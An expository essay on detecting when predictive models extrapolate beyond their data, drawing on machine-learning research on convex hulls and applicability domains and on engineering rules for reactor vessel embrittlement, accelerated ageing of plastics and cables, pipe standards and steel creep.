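# Detecting when AI predictions go beyond the data that support them

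## What it means for a prediction to go beyond its data

A predictive model learns a relation between measured inputs and an outcome from past observations, and can then predict an outcome for any input. Extrapolation is prediction for conditions that those observations do not cover. An extrapolated prediction looks like any other, a number that often has an error bar. This problem is most serious when people cannot wait for the true outcome. Engineers who write rules for ageing materials and researchers in machine learning have both looked for ways to recognise extrapolation and attach a warning, or flag, to the affected predictions.

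The steel vessel around a nuclear reactor's core is such a case. Operators cannot replace it, and neutrons leaking from the core slowly make it brittle. Engineers measure the damage as an embrittlement shift, the rise in the temperature below which the steel breaks in a brittle way. They describe the vessel's exposure by flux, the number of neutrons arriving per square centimetre per second, and fluence, the total accumulated over time. In *Predictions and Uncertainty Estimates of Reactor Pressure Vessel Steel Embrittlement*, Jacobs, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of ten neural networks, each on a resampled version of the data, to predict the shift from the steel's content of six elements, its temperature, the flux and the fluence. They wanted to predict the shift for a vessel kept running for 80 to 100 years, at a flux of about 3×10¹⁰ and a fluence near 10²⁰. For a hypothetical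 steel of median composition, the ensemble predicted a shift of about 100 °C, give or take 13 to 15 °C.

Neither the flux nor the fluence is unusual on its own, but the combination is rare. The main collection of surveillance results, which come from capsules of steel samples kept inside working reactors, covers fluxes from the mid-10⁸ range to about 10¹² and fluences from 10¹⁶ to 2×10²⁰. One group of samples from a test reactor, which irradiates steel much faster than a power plant does, reached a fluence of 1.4×10²⁰, but at roughly a hundred times the vessel's flux. Some surveillance samples match the vessel's flux at fluences of about 4×10¹⁹, the amount delivered by forty years of operation, but few match it at higher fluences.

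Fluence is flux multiplied by time, so a sample at a flux of 3×10¹⁰ takes 3.3 billion seconds, or about 106 years, to reach a fluence of 10²⁰. No sample can have that history, because it would have had to enter a reactor two decades before the first reactor was built. At 4×10¹⁰, also a typical flux for a vessel, reaching the same fluence still takes about 80 years.

The support of a data set is the region of input conditions, taken jointly, in which the data-generating process produces observations. The old vessel's flux and fluence are each within the recorded range, so checking one variable at a time would not flag it, but the combination is outside the support. The two ranges together form a rectangle, and the data fill only part of it because a sample can't accumulate more fluence than its flux multiplied by its years in place. This limit excludes the corner with low flux and high fluence,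 where the vessel lies. With nine inputs, there are 36 such pairs to check, in addition to combinations of three or more.

### What the data can and cannot fix

In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) define interpolation as inference about the outcome at inputs inside the support of the data, and extrapolation as inference at inputs outside it. Predicting the outcome for the vessel at a fluence of 2×10¹⁹, with surveillance samples on all sides, is therefore interpolation, while predicting it at 10²⁰ is extrapolation.

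Observations can determine the average outcome only on the support of the data. Let f(x) be the average outcome at input x, and let g be any function that equals zero everywhere on the support. Then f and f + g fit every observation equally well, including any future observation from the same process. Because g can take any values outside the support, more data from that process cannot determine f there. Predicting outside the support therefore requires further assumptions or knowledge. Pfister and Bühlmann sort these into an assumed formula, such as a straight line; an assumed property of the curve, such as smoothness or periodicity; and knowledge of the mechanism, such as a physical law.

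Jacobs and colleagues gave their networks more than 9,000 artificial data points with a shift of zero at very low fluence. This addition was harmless because steel that has received very few neutrons has hardly changed. At high fluence, there is no known value to constrain the curve.

A model's predictions outside its data depend on an assumption, even if nobody chose one. Ensembles of decision trees predict a constant past the last observation. Common neural networks divide the input space into pieces, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that no data lie beyond the outermost pieces to bound them, so the network continues its behavior at the edge indefinitely. Extrapolation can still work well. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for a class of very smooth functions, the error outside the data shrinks at a known rate even when the inputs shift a long way, within a region whose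 size depends on how regular the function is. But this result still assumes that the function is regular outside the data.

In practice, the line between predictions within the data and predictions beyond them is unclear. The support is a property of the process that generates the data, and an analyst has only a finite sample from that process. Pfister and Bühlmann note that the support is often unknown and hard to estimate when there are several inputs. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) adds that extrapolation is often necessary even inside the support, in the tails, where data are sparse. The term therefore also has to cover predictions for which there are too few data to determine the answer.

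Extrapolation is a property of a single prediction, whereas covariate shift and concept shift describe changes in a whole population of cases. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. As a fleet of reactors ages, more of its vessels reach fluences of 3 or 4×10¹⁹, but the steel responds to neutrons as it did before. All these vessels may still lie inside the support. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' outcomes, lists factors missing from the data among the causes. One such factor for steel is its strength before irradiation, which is not among the nine inputs of the embrittlement ensemble. A batch of vessels with a different heat treatment could match older ones on all nine inputs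 and still embrittle differently, and no measure of distance computed from those inputs would reveal the difference.

Extrapolation can also make concept shift impossible to measure. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a method that divides a model's loss of accuracy between a changed relation between inputs and outcomes and a change in the inputs themselves. The method can compare relations only at inputs that the old and new populations share. Where they share none, according to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the change in the relation is ill-defined and cannot be estimated. If a slow process matters at low flux but had no time to act in the test reactors, the existing data cannot reveal it.

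### Three things a flag might mean

A flag on the 100 °C prediction could mean that the input is unusual, that the prediction is probably wrong, or that the error bar of 13 to 15 °C can no longer be trusted. These are easy to confuse because they often, but not always, occur together.

A line fitted to the length of a steel rod between 20 and 60 °C predicts its length at 80 °C well, even though that temperature lies outside the data, because thermal expansion is close to linear over that range. In contrast, the fatigue lives of nominally identical specimens under one load scatter widely, so the predicted life of the next specimen will probably be well off, even though the input is typical of the data. An error bar that reflects the scatter is still correct. If ten models all continue the same straight line past the last observation, they barely disagree, so an error bar based on their disagreement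 is tiny whether or not the true curve bends.

*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines each of the three meanings separately and tests the definitions on several data sets, including one on irradiated steel. Under the first definition, a material is out of domain if its chemistry is unlike that of the training materials. Under the second, it is out of domain if the model does no better than predicting the average every time. Under the third, it is out of domain if the error estimates are less accurate than a naive estimate that is the same for every case. All three problems tended to grow with distance from the training data, so one measure of distance can often be used to detect them all.

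A model can fail even when its inputs are familiar. When Schultz and colleagues shuffled the outcomes of an artificial data set so that they were unrelated to the inputs, the model became useless everywhere, although the inputs were as familiar as before. Some groups of test points had small errors but bad error estimates. The reverse can also happen, and Schultz and colleagues argue that a model with large errors and accurate estimates of them still gives useful information about the case. They leave open whether such a case belongs inside the domain.

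In a fourth combination, seen in image classifiers, the input is unlike the training data but the model still makes a confident prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs. It may label an airplane a dog with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that separate dogs from cats. Its training did not require it to learn what airplanes look like. A blurred photograph of a cat, on the other hand, can produce an uncertain prediction. Uncertainty about which label is right is therefore different from evidence that the input is unlike the training data.

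The third meaning may be the most serious for the vessel. An engineer can allow for an uncertain prediction with a safety margin, but only if the estimated uncertainty used to set the margin is about right.

### Why a random test misses the problem

The usual test of a model trains it on a random part of the data, say four-fifths, and measures its average error on the rest. This average weights each kind of input by how often it appears in the data, so inputs outside the support have no weight. Adding 50 °C to every temperature prediction there would not change the score.

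Withholding whole groups of data is a harder test than withholding random entries. When Jacobs and colleagues withheld entire databases instead, the embrittlement ensemble's typical error rose from about 12 to 29 °C. Adding training data can even improve the score on a random test while making predictions outside the data worse. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) found this in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, where they trained models to predict the energies of crystals while withholding every compound that contained a chosen element. When they withheld hydrogen and enlarged the training set from ten thousand to a million materials, the error on randomly held-out materials without hydrogen kept falling, but the error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold.

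However, a withheld group is not always outside the data. Most models did well across more than 700 such tests. One graph-based network explained over 95 per cent of the variation in energy for 85 per cent of the withheld elements in one large database. Li, Rubungo and colleagues then found that most of the withheld materials lay in regions of the models' numerical representations that the training data covered well. Even when they withheld all materials with five or more elements, 92 per cent of the test cases lay in covered regions, although earlier researchers had presented predicting such materials as a feat of generalisation. A material can therefore belong to a chemical group absent from the training data and still be close to known materials in a model's representation. Whether it counts as outside the data depends on the coordinates used to describe it, an issue machine-learning researchers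 have debated since 2021.

### The convex-hull dispute

The convex hull of the data is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Courrieu proposed it in 1994 as the region where a neural network's output is valid, according to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside it. The hull works well for flux and fluence. Every sample falls within the limit set by its years in place, and that limit is a straight line. When all the points lie on one side of a straight line, their hull does too, so it excludes the corner with the old vessel.

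*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines data with many input variables, starting from a theorem about N points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the others goes to one if N exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$ and to zero if N falls short of it. At d = 100, the threshold is about eleven trillion points. It is so high because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so a new point is almost always extreme in some direction.

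Photographs occupy a thin, curved sheet within the set of all possible pixel patterns, but this does not stop new ones from falling outside the hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues tested points on a single curve winding through many dimensions. The number of points needed to enclose new ones still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. They also tested features from a network trained on the ImageNet photographs. With ten features, 90 per cent of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With twenty features it was 26 per cent, and with thirty, 1 per cent. Since such networks classify new images well, they concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy and called for better geometric definitions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports the same pattern in a 64-dimensional feature space,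 but calls the extrapolation "significant yet limited" because test images fall outside the hull without being far from it.

The most direct reply came from Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He compressed the 128 activities in a network's last hidden layer into a few numbers and checked that the network could still classify from them. Four to eight numbers were enough, and in those coordinates nearly all test images lay inside the hull. This is less decisive than it sounds, because Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that common compression methods can make points appear to lie between others when none do in the original space. The two results are compatible, since bending the coordinates changes which points the hull contains.

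Bonnasse-Gahot's second result is stronger evidence than his first. When the activities were compressed to sixteen numbers, about half the test images fell outside the hull, so he could compare the two explanations. Distance to the nearest training image predicted errors much better than membership of the hull did. Predictions were usually right for images outside the hull but close to a training image, and often wrong for images inside the hull but far from any training image. The link between distance and errors also held in the uncompressed activities, so compression did not create it.

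Later work has mostly taken the same approach. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) defines interpolation in the network's learned features and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a graded measure, because predictions just outside the hull may still be reliable. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits classified printed digits more accurately where they resembled the training digits in the network's feature space. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) keeps the hull but distinguishes, among the points outside it, those that lie in a direction in which the data do not vary at all. If a database of steel samples contained only data at 290 °C, a prediction for 270 °C would be of this kind, even though the difference looks small.

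The theorem matters little for a model with nine inputs. In Balestriero and colleagues' experiments with ten features, 81 to 95 per cent of test images fell inside the hull, though with training sets of 50,000 or more. With few inputs, the hull tends to err in the other direction and include too much. Schultz and colleagues give the example of data points arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. *Everything all at once* (2025), on mixtures of environmental exposures, also warns that a region inside the hull may have little or no data. A measure of how densely the training data surround a point avoids both problems, but it does not predict the error of each case. In the materials tests of Li and colleagues, average error fell as density rose, but some materials in dense regions still had large errors.

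## Setting limits in advance: the extrapolation rules of ageing standards

Engineers who write standards for ageing materials decide in advance how far beyond the tests a prediction may go, whereas we can use a density measure to assess a prediction only after collecting the data and choosing the coordinates. The engineers often set the limit as a multiple of the longest test, and it applies to everyone who uses the standard. Regulators of reactor vessels do something similar with fluence.

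A water company may want to know how strong a plastic pipe will be after 50 years, but the plastic may have come on the market last year. Laboratories therefore age samples faster by using higher temperatures or heavier loads than the pipe would meet in service. They fit a law to the results and use it to predict a much longer life under milder conditions. The data have the same kind of gap as those for the old vessel. Some tests are hot and short and others are cool and short, but none lasts 50 years at the service temperature.

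### From oven time to service time

For ageing by heat, the usual law is the one that Svante Arrhenius proposed in 1889 for the rate r of a chemical reaction:

$$r = A\,e^{-E/RT}$$

Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and A is a constant of the reaction. E is the activation energy, the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react. The higher the barrier, the more strongly the rate depends on temperature.

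Suppose that a sample fails once a fixed amount of reaction has taken place. Its time to failure is then inversely proportional to the rate. Dividing the rate in the oven by the rate in service cancels A and leaves the acceleration factor:

$$F = \exp\left[\frac{E}{R}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{service}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

One day in the oven counts as F days in service. For example, cable insulation might be intended for use at 50 °C (323 K), and samples might wear out after 200 days in an oven at 110 °C (383 K). With an activation energy of 77.2 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), E/R is about 9,286 K. The reciprocals of the two temperatures differ by 0.000485. Multiplying this difference by E/R gives 4.5, so F is $e^{4.5}$, or 90. The 200 days in the oven are equivalent to 18,000 days in service, or about 49 years.

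With an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol, F would be 340 and the same 200 days would correspond to 186 years. The prediction depends heavily on the activation energy, which cannot be estimated from a single test. Laboratories therefore repeat the test at several temperatures and plot the logarithm of the time to failure against 1/T. If the law holds, the points lie on a straight line whose slope gives the activation energy.

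### When the mechanism changes

The formula assumes that the same reaction controls the damage in the oven and in service. If a different reaction takes over between the two temperatures, the oven results can fall on a straight line even though the relationship changes slope just below the lowest test temperature.

Oxygen supply is one common cause. At ordinary temperatures, oxygen soaks all the way through a plastic, so it ages evenly. OST's *Long term behaviour of thermoplastic materials*, a text from a Swiss university of applied sciences, explains that in a hot oven the reaction can use up oxygen faster than it diffuses in, so the interior of a thick sample runs short. The test then measures a process that hardly occurs in service. Melting is another cause. A test above the temperature at which a plastic's crystals melt reveals little about how it ages with the crystals intact.

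Jacobson and Celina (2026), in *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies*, examined how nuclear plants apply the Arrhenius law to cables and seals that may have to last 80 years. They analysed a large compilation of activation energies for the ageing of plastics, rubbers and other polymers. The average was 100 kJ/mol, but it fell to about 82 when they kept only the values measured below 100 °C. In the cable example, an engineer who measured 100 kJ/mol in hot ovens would predict 186 years, but if 82 were the right value between 110 and 50 °C, the insulation would last 65 years. Most of the low-temperature values come from measurements of how fast a sample consumes oxygen, an early sign of ageing that doesn't translate directly into cracked insulation. Still, activation energy also drops within single materials. In one neoprene cable jacket, it was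 96 kJ/mol above 80 °C and about 76 at 25 °C.

Swedish nuclear plants' shared requirements limit the acceleration factor to 250 and require engineers to assume an activation energy of 0.8 electronvolts (77.2 kJ/mol) when they do not know the actual value. Under these two rules, a test representing 80 years of service for a cable at 50 °C must last at least 117 days, in an oven no hotter than about 127 °C. If the engineer claims a higher activation energy, the test reaches the cap at a lower oven temperature. The 100 kJ/mol in the example gives a factor of 340, so the engineer could not use that test without further evidence.

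A supplier can exceed an acceleration factor of 250 by showing that the law holds over the whole temperature range from oven to service and by analysing the oxygen supply. Many of the specialists whom Jacobson and Celina consulted thought this limit fairly reasonable, but the scientists among them preferred one fitted to each material. Only Sweden and, to some degree, Finland seem to use a general cap. Other countries limit the test temperature or set a minimum duration, and these rules are not always strict. A 1974 American standard accepted 100 hours in the oven for 40 years of service, an acceleration factor of about 3,500. The default activation energy is less cautious than it looks, because about 13 per cent of the compiled values lie below it, rising to 37 per cent among values measured below 100 °C.

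A long test can support a lifetime prediction even when the activation energy is unknown. One rubber insulation took about seven years to wear out at 99 °C. Its life at 50 °C would be shorter than 60 years only if the acceleration factor were below 8.6, which means an average activation energy under 44 kJ/mol. Few measured values are that low, so such a short life is very unlikely. A 200-day test at 110 °C leaves no such margin, because the predicted life falls below 50 years once the activation energy drops to the Swedish default.

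### Plastic pipes: ISO 9080

ISO 9080, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), turns this reasoning into a table. It is usually used to find the stress that a plastic pipe can withstand for 50 years at 20 °C with water inside. The first edition dates from 2003, and the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Plastics piping and ducting systems* (2004) reproduces it in full.

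Laboratories hold lengths of pipe under water pressure at two or more temperatures and record when each one leaks. At every temperature they need at least 30 results, with at least four beyond 7,000 hours and one beyond 9,000, which is just over a year. They then fit the equation

$$\log t = c_1 + \frac{c_2}{T} + c_3\log\sigma + c_4\frac{\log\sigma}{T}$$

where t is the time to failure and σ is the stress in the pipe wall. The second term is the Arrhenius law, and the last lets the effect of temperature depend on stress. The standard allows no further terms, on the grounds that they might improve the fit but would make the predictions more uncertain. The final result is a lower limit on the strength, set so that a pipe should exceed it with a probability of 97.5 per cent.

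A pipe can stretch and burst at high stress, or fail at low stress as a brittle crack slowly grows through the wall. On a logarithmic plot of stress against time to failure, each kind of failure follows its own straight line, and the second is usually steeper. The lines meet at a bend called the knee. If all the tests end before the knee, extrapolating the first line overestimates the pipe's strength in later years.

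The standard therefore requires a search for a knee at each temperature. The analyst tries a series of positions, fits two joined lines for each and keeps the best fit. If the two lines fit significantly better than one, the analyst accepts the knee and fits the two kinds of failure separately. In the standard's example, a plastic at 40 °C had a knee at 10.6 megapascals and 1,927 hours. The knee was only just significant, with a probability of 0.044 against a threshold of 0.05.

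The prediction may extend to a time limit $t_e = k_e \times t_{\max}$. To find $t_{\max}$, the analyst averages the logarithms of the five longest failure times at one temperature, and may include pipes that have not yet failed. The factor $k_e$ depends on how far that test temperature is above the temperature of the prediction.

| Test hotter than the prediction by at least | Factor for polyolefins, such as polyethylene | Factor for PVC |
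|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | none | 2.5 |
| 10 °C | 2.5 | 5 |
| 15 °C | 4 | 10 |
| 20 °C | 6 | 25 |
| 25 °C | 12 | 50 |
| 30 °C | 18 | 100 |
| 35 °C | 30 | 100 |
| 40 °C | 50 | 100 |
| 50 °C | 100 | 100 |

These factors come from the Arrhenius law, with an activation energy of 110 kJ/mol for polyolefins and 178 kJ/mol for PVC. For a polyolefin tested at 110 °C, the law gives factors of 2.5, 19 and 56 for predictions at temperatures 10, 30 and 40 °C lower, close to the table's 2.5, 18 and 50. For a prediction 50 °C lower, the law gives 178, but the table allows only 100. The table is much stricter than the law for cooler tests. For a test at 60 °C and a prediction at 20 °C, the law gives about 226, while the table allows 50.

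The 110 kJ/mol is a cautious value for failures beyond the knee, so the factor is a cautious estimate of how much longer brittle failure takes at the lower temperature, and therefore of how long it could go undetected there. In the example, the knee at 40 °C occurs at 1,927 hours. Multiplying this by 6, the factor for a 20-degree gap, puts the knee at 20 °C at about 11,600 hours or later. The longest test at 20 °C lasted 5,137 hours, so it could not have revealed the knee.

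The longest permitted prediction can also be calculated from the example's data. At 60 °C, the five longest failure times were 15,911, 15,090, 8,232, 6,841 and 6,345 hours. Averaging their logarithms gives a $t_{\max}$ of 9,698 hours. An ordinary average would give 10,484, so using logarithms reduces the influence of one or two unusually durable pipes. For a prediction at 20 °C, the temperature difference is 40 °C and the factor is 50. The limit is therefore 50 × 9,698, or about 485,000 hours. This is 55 years, which is enough for the usual 50-year target.

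The tests at 40 °C ran longer, with a $t_{\max}$ of about 13,200 hours, but their factor is only 6, so on their own they would permit a prediction of nine years. The 60 °C tests permit less than seven years for a pipe in service at 40 °C. Raising the test temperature therefore extends the limit far more than lengthening the tests does. Doubling the length of the tests doubles the limit, and so does raising the hottest test from 60 to 70 °C. For plastics such as polyethylene, the hottest test must stay at least 15 °C below the melting point, because closer to melting the plastic would behave like a different material.

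Strictly, this data set would not qualify for extrapolation to 55 years. The standard requires four pipes to last beyond 7,000 hours, but only three did at 60 °C and none did at 20 °C. The second edition, ISO's *Plastics piping and ducting systems* (2012), changed the example's data to comply with the rules and also tightened the rules. One test temperature must now be 20 or 23 °C, neighbouring temperatures may be at most 50 °C apart, and all pipes must come from the same batch.

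The method permits no prediction past the time limit, however small the statistical error. To extend the limit, an engineer has to run hotter or longer tests, or show by experiment that the material qualifies for a larger extrapolation factor. The Plastics Pipe Institute's *Recommended Design Factors and Design Coefficients for Thermoplastic Pressure Pipe* (2025) explains that engineers add a separate safety margin by rounding the predicted strength down to a standard value, so that 9.8 megapascals becomes 8, and then dividing it by a coefficient greater than one. That coefficient accounts for service conditions and does not extend the time limit. Even a prediction within the limit does not guarantee how long a particular pipe will last. In 2012 the committee removed every reference to lifetime from the standard, because it covers only the calculation of long-term strength.

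### Insulation, plastics and rubber

Standards for electrical insulation rate a material by its temperature index, the temperature at which a chosen property, such as strength, takes 20,000 hours (about 2.3 years) to decline to an agreed level. They also use a halving interval, the rise in temperature that halves this time. An insulation with an index of 130 and a halving interval of 10 should last about 10,000 hours at 140 °C and 40,000 at 120 °C.

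The method requires that the Arrhenius line be practically straight and that the material not go through a transition, such as melting, anywhere in the range. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) states both conditions in *Electrical insulating materials* (2025). A companion IEC standard, also titled *Electrical insulating materials* (2021), contains a statistical test of straightness and a table of what to do when a data set fails it.

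For plastics, ISO 2578 (ISO, 1998) limits extrapolation by requiring tests at three or more temperatures, with the coolest mild enough for samples to last at least 5,000 hours. The usual target is 20,000 hours, so the prediction extends to at most four times the lifetime at the coolest test. If lifetime halves with every 10 °C rise, that corresponds to a temperature about 20 °C below the coolest test. A laboratory can shorten the extrapolation by adding a cooler, longer test. The pipe standard allows a hundredfold extrapolation, but it also requires year-long tests near the service temperature. ISO 11346 does for rubber what ISO 2578 does for plastics. According to IEC, both ISO standards use less rigorous statistics and a narrower range of experimental techniques than IEC's own standard.

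An insulation that fails the statistical tests can still receive a temperature index, but the laboratory reports the index in a format that shows whether the data met all the tests. An earlier format gave a confidence limit alongside the index. The committee dropped that limit because few people understood or used it, but kept the statistical tests behind it. Anyone designing a flag for a predictive model faces the same problem, because people may not understand or use a correct measure of uncertainty.

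### Creep in steel

Steel in a hot power plant slowly stretches under a steady load and eventually breaks, a process called creep. Designers need the stress that a steel can bear for 100,000 hours or more at its working temperature. As with plastics, they use hotter tests in place of longer ones. A common tool is the Larson–Miller parameter, which combines temperature and time to rupture in a single number:

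$$P = T\,(C + \log t)$$

At a given stress, P should be the same at every temperature. Rearranging the equation gives log t = P/T − C, which is the Arrhenius law with an activation energy that depends on stress. If C is 20, a typical value for steels, a test of about 4,400 hours at 650 °C is equivalent to one of 100,000 hours at 600 °C.

Specialists trust such predictions only up to about three times as long as the longest test. As Holmström (2010) points out in *Engineering Tools for Robust Creep Modeling*, a design life of 100,000 hours then requires tests longer than 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years. Most conventional power plants are designed for 200,000 hours, which would require tests of more than seven years, and long creep tests are expensive. Even a well-supported value is approximate. The published strength of a steel is an average of assessments by several experts,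 who do not always agree, and individual samples scatter by about 20 per cent around it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of formula, because several formulas can fit the same test results but give different predictions beyond the range tested. Between 1992 and 1996, the European Creep Collaborative Committee (ECCC) developed checks to apply after fitting a formula. ECCC's *The Post Assessment Tests (PATs)* describes them in three groups.

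The first group concerns physical realism. The assessor plots the predicted curve of stress against rupture time for each temperature and checks how well it fits the data. The curves must not cross, merge or turn back, since a crossing would mean that a hotter sample outlasts a cooler one under the same stress. They also must not fall too steeply. If rupture time is proportional to $\sigma^{-m}$, m must stay above 1.5, so that halving the stress multiplies the rupture time by at least 2.8. These conditions apply both within and beyond the range of the data, and checking them requires no new measurements.

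The second group of tests checks how well the model fits within the range of the data. The assessor plots predicted against measured rupture times and checks the scatter, as well as the position and slope of the average line. A model can pass this check for the steel as a whole and still be wrong for particular batches, so the assessor repeats it for each of the batches with the most test results.

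In the third group, the assessor removes data and fits the model again. One test discards a random half of the results with durations between a tenth of the longest test duration and the longest. The other discards the tenth of the results with the lowest stresses at each main temperature. Both remove the data closest to service conditions. If the predicted strength changes much (the usual tolerance is 10 per cent), it depended on a few long tests. This resembles withholding whole groups of data in machine learning, except that the assessor compares two predictions with each other, whereas a test on withheld data compares a prediction with the actual results.

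An assessment fails if it fails a mandatory test, and passes with restrictions if it fails only optional ones. ECCC stresses that the tests do not establish whether an assessment is good or bad, and that one with a failed test may still suit its purpose if the assessor can justify it. The limit is therefore less strict than the time limit for pipes, which allows no such justification. The checks do not depend on the form of the model, so an assessor could also apply them to a neural network that predicts rupture times. The checks for realism would matter more there, because nothing in an ordinary network stops its curves from crossing.

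### The case of Grade 91

Grade 91, a steel with about 9 per cent chromium that power plants use at around 600 °C, is a hard test for these rules. In *Creep Crack Growth Prediction of Very Long Term P91 Steel*, Maleki, Mehmanparast and Nikbin (2013) collected results from creep tests that lasted from a few hundred hours to almost 70,000. They fitted the average rate of stretching as a power of the stress. The exponent was 13 in short tests at high stress and 600 °C, but 5 in long tests at low stress.

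Reducing the stress by 20 per cent slows the stretching about 18-fold if the exponent is 13, but only threefold if it is 5. The error in strength is smaller but still serious. Suppose a designer wants the steel to stretch ten times more slowly than it does at the stress where the exponent changes. The law from the short tests gives 84 per cent of that stress and the law from the long tests gives 63 per cent, so a designer who relied on the short tests would set the stress about a third too high.

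The steel also became less ductile at lower stresses. Samples stretched less before breaking, so their lives lengthened by less than the slower stretching alone would suggest. This affected predictions of how fast cracks grow, which depend on how far the steel can stretch before it fails. When Maleki and colleagues assumed a stretch of 18 per cent, the value at the change of exponent, their model's predictions ran through the middle of the measured growth rates. To cover the fastest cracks, they had to assume 0.8 per cent, which counts only the stretching up to the end of the steady phase.

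The change is clearly in the dangerous direction, but its size is uncertain. The samples came from batches with different heat treatments, few of the tests were long, and the team chose where the exponent changes partly by judgement, preferring to be cautious.

The limit of three times the longest test would have stopped the worst predictions. A laboratory whose longest test ran 10,000 hours could not have claimed a strength for 100,000 hours. A laboratory with 35,000-hour tests could have, but those tests would have ended too early to detect a change that began at 50,000 hours. The limit restricts how far an error can grow, but it cannot show when a new mechanism begins.

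The post-assessment tests depend on the same data. If all the results come from before the change, the curves look realistic, the fit is good, and removing half of the longest tests does not change the prediction, because the remaining ones follow the same law. Stability then shows only that the data are consistent with each other. The post-assessment tests become useful once the data set includes a few results from beyond the change. Those results have the lowest stresses, so the check that removes them should shift the prediction and expose the problem. The minimum slope of 1.5 would probably not help, since a steel can lose much of its expected strength while its exponent falls from 13 to 5.

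ISO 9080's search for a knee would have had a better chance of finding the change in exponent, which Maleki and colleagues saw across the range of temperatures they examined. If heat makes this change happen sooner, as it does with the knee in plastic pipes, hotter tests of moderate length can reveal it years before tests at 600 °C do. An analyst who looks for a knee at each temperature and fits the results on either side separately can apply the steeper decline at the service temperature. Fitting a single smooth curve to all the results may hide the knee, particularly when short tests far outnumber long ones.

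## A regulatory limit under strain: reactor vessel steel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates how engineers predict the embrittlement of reactor vessels. *Radiation Embrittlement of Reactor Vessel Materials* (Regulatory Guide 1.99, Revision 2, 1988) contains a formula and the conditions under which engineers may use it, like the standard for plastic pipes. When the guide appeared, American reactors had licences for 40 years. Some now have licences for 80 years, and the formula predicts too little embrittlement at fluences that the conditions allow.

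### The 1988 formula

The formula gives the average embrittlement shift, ΔT, in degrees Fahrenheit:

$$\Delta T = CF \times f^{\,0.28-0.10\log_{10} f}$$

Here f is the fluence in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, counting only neutrons with energies above one million electronvolts. CF, the chemistry factor, depends on how much copper and nickel the steel contains, and engineers look it up in a table. A plate with 0.14 per cent copper and 0.60 per cent nickel has a chemistry factor of 100 °F, and a weld with the same copper and nickel has one of 142 °F. When f is 1, the second part of the formula equals 1, so the chemistry factor is simply the shift at a fluence of 10¹⁹. For the plate, the formula gives these shifts:

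| Fluence (neutrons per cm²) | Predicted shift |
|---|---|
| 1×10¹⁹ | 100 °F (56 °C) |
| 3×10¹⁹ | 129 °F (72 °C) |
| 6×10¹⁹ | 144 °F (80 °C) |
| 10×10¹⁹ | 151 °F (84 °C) |
| 25×10¹⁹ | 157 °F (87 °C) |
| 50×10¹⁹ | 154 °F (85 °C) |

The curve flattens because the exponent shrinks as fluence grows. If L is the logarithm of f, the logarithm of the second part of the formula is 0.28L − 0.10L². This is a parabola that peaks at L = 1.4, or a fluence of 2.5×10²⁰. Beyond the peak, the formula predicts that more radiation makes steel less brittle. Creep assessments have a rule that a predicted curve must not turn back, and applying it to this curve beyond the peak would have exposed the problem.

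The NRC projects that the highest fluences in American vessels after 80 years will be about 10²⁰, well short of the peak. But the term that produces the peak also flattens the curve at much lower fluences. Doubling the fluence from 1×10¹⁹ to 2×10¹⁹ raises the predicted shift by 19 per cent, but doubling it from 5×10¹⁹ to 10×10¹⁹ raises it by only 8 per cent.

The NRC took this shape from two statistical studies of results from working reactors. Both recommended a curve that is steep at low fluence and flatter at high fluence, with a slope of 0.25 to 0.30 at 10¹⁹ on a logarithmic plot. The formula has a slope of 0.28 there and is based on only 177 measurements. Rudland, Hiser and colleagues explain in *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (2022) that the developers had too few data to fit the curve at high fluence and probably did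 not expect anyone to use it there.

Engineers add the predicted shift to the unirradiated steel's reference temperature, then add a margin of two standard deviations. The total determines how much pressure the vessel may hold at each temperature while it heats up or cools down. The guide's standard deviation for the shift is 28 °F for welds and 17 °F for plates and forgings. If engineers know a plate's initial reference temperature exactly, the margin is 34 °F (19 °C). Except for very small shifts, the margin is the same at every fluence, so it does not widen at fluences beyond the range of the data.

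### A written applicability domain

Regulatory Position 1.3 of the guide limits the formula to four listed grades of steel with a specified minimum yield strength of no more than 50,000 pounds per square inch, and to welds in these steels. The formula applies at a nominal temperature of 550 °F (288 °C). Engineers should assume greater embrittlement below 525 °F (274 °C) and may assume less above 590 °F (310 °C), but in either case they must justify the correction with actual data.

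Under the guide, users should also submit data to justify applying the formula beyond the fluence range in the guide's graph or the copper and nickel ranges in its tables. The same holds for steels whose composition is outside the range in the databases behind the guide.

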